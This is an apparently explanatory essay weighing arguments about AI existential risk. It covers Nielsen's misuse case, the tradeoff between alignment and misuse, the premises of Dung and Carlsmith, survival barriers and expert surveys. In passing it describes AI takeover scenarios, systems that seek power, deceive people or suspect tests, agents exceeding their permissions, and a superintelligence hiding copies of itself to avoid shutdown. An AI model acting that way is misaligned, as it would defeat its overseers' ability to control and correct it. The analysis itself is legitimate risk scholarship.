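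The scenario also includes much less detail about why the collapse would be permanent than about how it would begin. Blackouts and wars could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors who could rebuild. Accumulated harm may therefore be more dangerous as a contributor to some other catastrophe than on its own. For instance, a country whose citizens trust nobody would cope badly with an engineered pandemic.

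### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) argues that people focus too much on whether AI will escape human control. If AI gives its users enough power to destroy civilisation, civilisation is in danger even if every system obeys. Many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find rogue AI implausible, which Nielsen considers a mistake.

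Nielsen's argument builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Nielsen describes as the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one today. If one exists, faster science makes somebody more likely to find it. The same understanding of nature often leads to both cures and weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics as well as to nuclear bombs.

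A few people would probably use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, included people with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult made chemical and biological weapons and attacked several times, killing dozens of people. It didn't kill more partly because its members lacked competence, which AI might supply.

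Suppose one person in 10 million, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion, would want to destroy humanity. If only one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill, and skill were unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, the expected number would be 80. These figures are invented, but they show how wider access to a skill can create a danger even if people become no more malicious.

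Nielsen assumes AI with superhuman ability in most fields, and the argument is weaker without it. AI of human ability could help an amateur do what experts can already do, but it would be less likely to discover a recipe that has eluded them. It also can't supply materials by explaining how to use them. Nielsen notes that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a simple nuclear weapon was possible, but that nobody seems to have built one, perhaps because nuclear material is hard to obtain. Without superintelligence, the argument therefore has to assume that a recipe for ruin is already within reach of human experts, or that large numbers of AIs doing research would find one.

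Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects these safeguards to fail eventually. Anybody who can retrain a model may be able to remove them cheaply, and armies may not want them.

Nielsen gives more weight to the reply that defences will improve too. Governments can control laboratory equipment, require companies to screen orders for genetic material, and use AI to find attackers. People usually deal with the dangers of new technology as they appear, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions. But he worries that a sudden advance could leave institutions too little time to respond, and that some weapons may always be easier to use than to stop.

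The first worry applies less if AI improves gradually, because small attacks would probably come before large ones and give people reason to prepare. Scientists can also act before any attack. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that it could cause mass extinction. But voluntary restraint works only if everyone able to do the research agrees to it, and AI could make many more people able to do it.

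Most misuse would also fall far short of ending humanity's future, even if it killed a million people. Nielsen discusses such disasters alongside existential ones because they might lead to war or infrastructure failure, but each further step makes an existential catastrophe less certain.

### When obedience makes misuse easier

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that attempts to prevent one kind of catastrophe can make another more likely. An AI that reliably does what its controllers want is much less likely to try to take over than one with goals of its own, but it would be a better tool for controllers who want to take over themselves. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long and complicated plan with systems that kept pursuing other aims.

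They present this as a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, because some ways of aligning AI might not make misuse easier. However, they think many current techniques probably do. Nielsen adds that these techniques make AI easier to sell. Rewarding ChatGPT for answers that people rated highly made it much more polite, which contributed to its success and so to the race that followed.

Developers have reason to align AI even if doing so raises the risk from misuse, because it can lower the total risk. Suppose a misaligned system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and an aligned one a 2% chance, through misuse. Raising the chance that the system is aligned from 50% to 90% would cut the total risk from 6% to 2.8%, even though the risk from misuse would rise from 1% to 1.8%. Better alignment would increase the total risk only if a catastrophe were more likely from people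 misusing an aligned system than from a misaligned one.

Whether alignment reduces misuse also depends on whom the system obeys. A model that follows its developer's wishes over the user's can refuse to help with a biological weapon, so this kind of alignment reduces misuse by customers. It does not protect against misuse by the developer, or by a government that can order the developer to change the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore recommend combining alignment with external controls on AI and, above all, good governance.

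The risk of a dictatorship is smaller without superintelligence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If AI only had human ability, several companies and countries might have it, and they could resist anyone who tried to use it to rule the world. Within a single country, though, a ruler might only need obedient AI to replace the soldiers and officials who would otherwise refuse to take part. Other countries could remain free and might eventually help remove the ruler, so a dictatorship that began this way would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread across most of the world and lasted.

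## How strong the four claims are together

Four claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. If they are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. The argument for existential risk also requires that AI be able to overpower or displace humanity and that the result be permanent, and none of the four claims establishes either step. Dung and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have each set out the full argument, including these two steps.

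### Dung's argument

Dung's conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, is unusually strong. Humanity is permanently disempowered, in Dung's sense, if it can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is the likeliest way for this to happen. The argument has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
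2. If people can build such AI, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds such AI, somebody will build a misaligned version.
4. If somebody builds a misaligned version, at least one such system will try to disempower humanity.

The conclusion then follows almost automatically, because Dung defines "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried. This makes the difficult question of whether AI could win part of the first premise.

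The second premise is close to the claim that development is unlikely to stop. Dung supports it partly by pointing out that computing power gets cheaper and that new algorithms are hard to keep secret. If one company can build a dangerous system, many companies and governments will soon be able to, and eventually small groups of citizens will too. This also supports the third premise, since a single misaligned system among many would make it true. The claims about unpredictability, values and competition support it too. The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad's objections to arguments about power-seeking apply to it.

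None of the four claims supports the first premise. Dung thinks AI could satisfy it without superintelligence, by surpassing people in a few fields that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. Such systems would also process information faster than people, work without rest and exist in huge numbers. These advantages plausibly give AI some chance of winning, but the premise is that it would win whenever it tried. If "capable" meant having a 20% chance of success, the first premise would be much easier to accept, but the final probability would then be only a fifth as high, because most attempts would fail.

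Dung encourages readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Readers should consider the conclusion at least as likely as all the premises being true together, because humanity might also lose power in some other way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put a probability on each premise of the argument. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

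| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
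| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high values for the premises, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed most important.

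The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought developers might remove most tendencies to seek power by selecting strongly against them in training, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. The fifth is a large step because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less than the permanent defeat of humanity.

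By late 2026 the first two premises are close to settled. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and broken into well-defended test networks, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. If both premises were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would rise to about 10%. However, language models have mostly behaved well, which is a reason to lower the probability of the third premise, and agents have broken into other companies' systems, which is a reason to raise that of the fourth.

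### Long chains and long lists

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that aligning AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one 50% and put the chance of all three at 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps more likely.

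This mistake is easy to make with Carlsmith's fifth premise, which applies only to a world where AI has already caused enormous damage in pursuit of power and people have failed to prevent it. Such a world would probably be less able than ours to prevent worse damage.

People are also reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, so an argument looks weaker when somebody divides it into more steps. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of about 35%. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". To guard against it, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but admitted that this was a weak check for somebody already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A short argument can mislead too, because one broad premise may hide several doubtful steps.

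Finally, Carlsmith's figure covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power, or where misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

Adding up the chances of many routes can make the total too high. Twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 18%. If each chance were 0.01%, the total would be 0.2%, and hardly anyone can tell those two chances apart for an unprecedented event. Describing an event in more detail also makes it seem more likely. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people's estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than their estimate for death from natural causes.

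Routes to catastrophe can also overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will be so careless that AI takeover, gradual disempowerment and misuse would each be enough to ruin humanity's future. Adding the three risks gives 30%, but the chance of catastrophe is still 10%.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive AI. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough, and compare them to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

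| Survival story | What saves humanity | Which of the four claims would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult | Development is unlikely to stop |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Development is unlikely to stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Intelligence does not guarantee human values |
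| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Capable systems are hard to predict |

The match is imperfect, because alignment could save humanity even if intelligence can in principle be combined with any goal, as long as no capable system comes out of training with dangerous goals. Oversight only requires people to notice a dangerous plan in time, not to predict everything a system does.

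The claim about competition has no corresponding survival story because competition weakens three of the barriers at once. Rivals who distrust each other are less likely to agree to a ban, and they have less time for alignment and less money for oversight. If a ban has already failed because of fierce competition, alignment and oversight are probably weaker too, so each probability has to be conditional on the earlier barriers having failed.

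Suppose that each barrier has a 50% chance of failing in those circumstances. The technical barrier fails in half of all cases, and a ban fails in half of those, which leaves 25%. Bad goals reduce this to 12.5%, and failed oversight to 6.25%. Other values give very different results:

| Chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones did | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
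| 50% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |

Because the four probabilities are multiplied, an optimist and a pessimist who differ by a factor of nine about each barrier differ by a factor of 6,561 about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues still think the risk is at least about 5%. To keep it at 5% or below, someone who is 80% confident that a technical barrier or a ban will save humanity must also be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight. Cappelen and colleagues find this much confidence hard to justify, since each of these ways to survive faces serious difficulties.

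The method is useful because it requires optimists to say what they expect to save us. However, Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes every barrier look weaker. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. Almost any dangerous technology looks bad over a thousand years, and people would have centuries to improve their oversight.

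The result also depends on the number of barriers. For human-level AI, it seems reasonable to add a fifth, in which some systems try to seize control and people defeat them. Cappelen and colleagues do not need this barrier because they define "extremely powerful" AI as having the abilities required to threaten humanity's survival. If the fifth barrier also had a 50% chance of failing, the chance that every barrier fails would drop from 6.25% to about 3%.

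### Does the case need superintelligence after all?

Both Dung and Carlsmith say that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be enough. But parts of the case still rely on greater ability:

| Step | Where human-level AI is enough | Where the argument assumes more |
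|---|---|---|
| Capable systems are hard to predict | Present models already surprise their developers and often suspect tests | Yampolskiy's proof assumes a system smarter than its overseers |
| Development is unlikely to stop | Profit and distrust keep rivals going | Tan's model assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else |
| Intelligence does not guarantee human values | Clever people sometimes have terrible aims | Nothing more |
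| Competition reduces safety effort | Companies already feel pressure to release products quickly | Gan's figures end with AI well beyond human level |
| AI can overpower humanity | Very large numbers of copies might do it, with machines and weapons that people gave them | A single system, or a few, would need far greater ability |
| The result is permanent | Countries might be unable to reverse gradual disempowerment together | Finding every survivor or inventing an unstoppable weapon |

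The four claims themselves therefore depend little, if at all, on superintelligence. The difficulty is in the last two steps, where human-level AI has to make up for its lesser ability with greater numbers.

A critic could say that an argument based on large numbers of AIs still relies on superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of it: a mind of much higher quality than ours, a mind like ours that runs much faster, and a large group of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A hundred million tireless copies of an AI that worked together perfectly might count as the third form.

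This dispute is partly about words, but it shows what the modest argument has to assume. The argument doesn't require a mind that thinks of things no human could, but it does require many minds that cooperate far better than people do. People can estimate the number of copies from forecasts of chip production. It is much harder to estimate how well the copies would cooperate against humanity, and the copies have not shown any general ability to cooperate in this way.

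Comparisons with animals also depend on a large gap in ability. Dung observes that the fate of chimpanzees depends on human goals and suggests that people could end up in the same position with AI. But humans surpass chimpanzees at almost every intellectual task, whereas human-level AI would by definition surpass people only in some fields. Carlsmith calls a similar comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Carlsmith also warns that the six-premise argument covers some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

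The second claim, that development is unlikely to stop, implies that it is also unlikely to stop at human level, unless AI meets some technical barrier there. Someone who accepts the claim should therefore expect AI to become more capable than the modest argument assumes. The argument still works if AI goes further, because it needs only human-level AI. But human-level AI may be a brief stage, in which case much of the danger would come afterwards.

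### Time to correct mistakes

The most serious objection to the modest argument is that AI might stay near human level for many years. People would then have time to study it, and its early failures would be small enough to survive. If researchers aligned one human-level system, they could use copies of it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. AI is threatening partly because it can be copied in large numbers, but people could also use millions of those copies as safety researchers and guards.

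Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure and deceive the public, and that people might still contain them each time. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans that would previously have been politically impossible. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in some countries.

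The protection that warnings give depends on how many there are and how people respond. Suppose that a type of AI has a flaw, and that 1% of the failures it causes are catastrophic. If each lesser failure gives people a 50% chance of fixing the flaw for good, there is about a 2% chance that a catastrophe will come first. If each lesser failure gives them only a 5% chance, the risk rises to about 17%. If the chance of a fix stays at 50% but 10% of failures are catastrophic, there are fewer warnings, and the risk is about 18%.

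Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect a poor response or few warnings. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a hasty repair may only hide it. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also better judge which attempts to gain power people would notice, so warnings may become rarer while the problem remains. And even if everyone knows about the problem, some developers may go ahead because they think the risk is low or the reward is high. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, yet emissions have continued.

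Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. The incidents of 2026 mostly do not meet these conditions. People could blame several of them on a configuration error or missing safeguards, and companies responded with better monitoring and short pauses. These responses are reasonable after a small accident, but they do not show that governments would stop development after a larger one.

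Successful safety work might even remove the warning that people need. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safeguard prevents an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that safety researchers should work harder to turn accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban. This advice is risky if it makes anyone less willing to prevent accidents, because an accident would certainly do harm and might not lead to a ban. A well-publicised near-accident might provide the same warning without the deaths.

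Defenders of the modest argument can also reply that a few years may not be very long. If the number of agents that the world's chips can run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li reported, one million agents would become nearly 100 million in three years. Regulators who had learned to supervise the first million would then face a very different problem. Rivalry makes that time harder to use, because a company only a few months ahead cannot spend two years correcting a fault unless its competitors wait. Dung adds that every later developer would have to get alignment right too, or somebody would have to stop those who didn't.

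Another reply is that AI will speed up AI research and surpass human level within months. This may be true, but it relies on the argument from rapid improvement. The replies based on numbers and rivalry are more modest, but they show only that correction could fail. People will usually have more than one chance to correct AI if it stays near human level and they still control the chips and power stations it needs.

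### Why some people expect AI to remain manageable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this kind of optimism into a general view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it. A normal technology can still be important, as electricity and the internet are. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

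They also distinguish ability from power. A very capable system may still be unable to do much harm if people restrict its access and monitor what it does. Before a company put AI in charge of something important, the system would normally have to perform well in less important roles, where dangerous behavior would show up. They recommend that governments focus on resilience, so that society can withstand failures and misuse whatever form they take.

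This view challenges the step from capable AI to catastrophe more than it challenges the four claims. AI could be unpredictable, profitable and hastily built, and still lack the power to do irreversible harm. The slow spread of AI through most workplaces supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the average pace across the economy is weak evidence about the places where AI could do the most damage, and AI companies already let it write most of their code and do much of their research. The idea that AI must earn trust in minor roles also assumes that it behaves the same way in important ones, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

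*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related argument that Blake Richards and three colleagues made in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. According to this argument, even a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if we fully automated the economy, and it could use weapons of mass destruction only if it had access to the right infrastructure. People would therefore have several chances to stop before extinction.

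Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by the checkpoints that come after superintelligence, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous and then agree not to build it, and competition makes both less likely.

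Someone who assumes only human-level AI can't use most of this reply. A system of roughly human ability would still depend on people for electricity and chips, so the later checkpoints are a much stronger objection to the modest argument than to the one that Swoboda and colleagues defend. Gradual disempowerment is a better reply, because people could pass each checkpoint willingly.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI is dangerous only because of human failings, such as recklessness and poor judgement. On this view, people should correct those failings and need not study AI takeover. They reply that the argument is trivial if every mistake counts as a human failing, and that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. The modest argument already includes much of the point about human failings, since two of its four claims are about what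 people do under pressure. Reducing recklessness is therefore a sensible response to the modest argument, though hard to achieve.

A third popular argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased systems and false information. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it does. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed laws against AI-generated fakes while vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. The argument is also about what people should pay attention to, so even if it were correct, it would not show that the risk was small.

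### What experts estimate

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. The average was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

Other estimates are quite different. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist at 3%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade.

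Some of these figures cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control, and the periods range from ten years to an unlimited future. But the differences in definition are too small to explain all of the disagreement, since Hubinger's figure for a single decade is more than 25 times the superforecasters' figure for the rest of the century.

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked another group for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was higher, at 10%. The two answers can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Probably the researchers had no settled figure in mind and the second question made them think of a particular scenario.

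Nobody can check these estimates against experience either. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but an existential catastrophe would happen at most once. Track records on related questions help only a little. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than specialists have, which is a reason to trust them less about AI. But forecasting how capable AI will become is different from forecasting whether people will keep control of it.

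The people who give estimates are not a representative group. Only a minority of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and people often choose to work on AI safety because they already think the danger is large. Carlsmith acknowledges this about his own friends and colleagues, and expects it to have biased him in ways that are hard to correct. Employees of AI companies, on the other hand, have financial reasons to think their work is safe.

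Expert estimates are still evidence that many informed people don't regard the risk as negligible. But they can't settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and averaging them doesn't help much if many of the experts rely on the same few arguments.

The reasons behind the numbers may be more informative. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from its failures.

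The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the language models may have misread some of their arguments. But evidence can reduce disagreements about causes and forecasts. Researchers can already measure how fast AI improves, how often agents exceed their permissions, and how long companies take to notice. It will be harder to find out whether people could recover from a very large failure, because small failures provide only indirect evidence.
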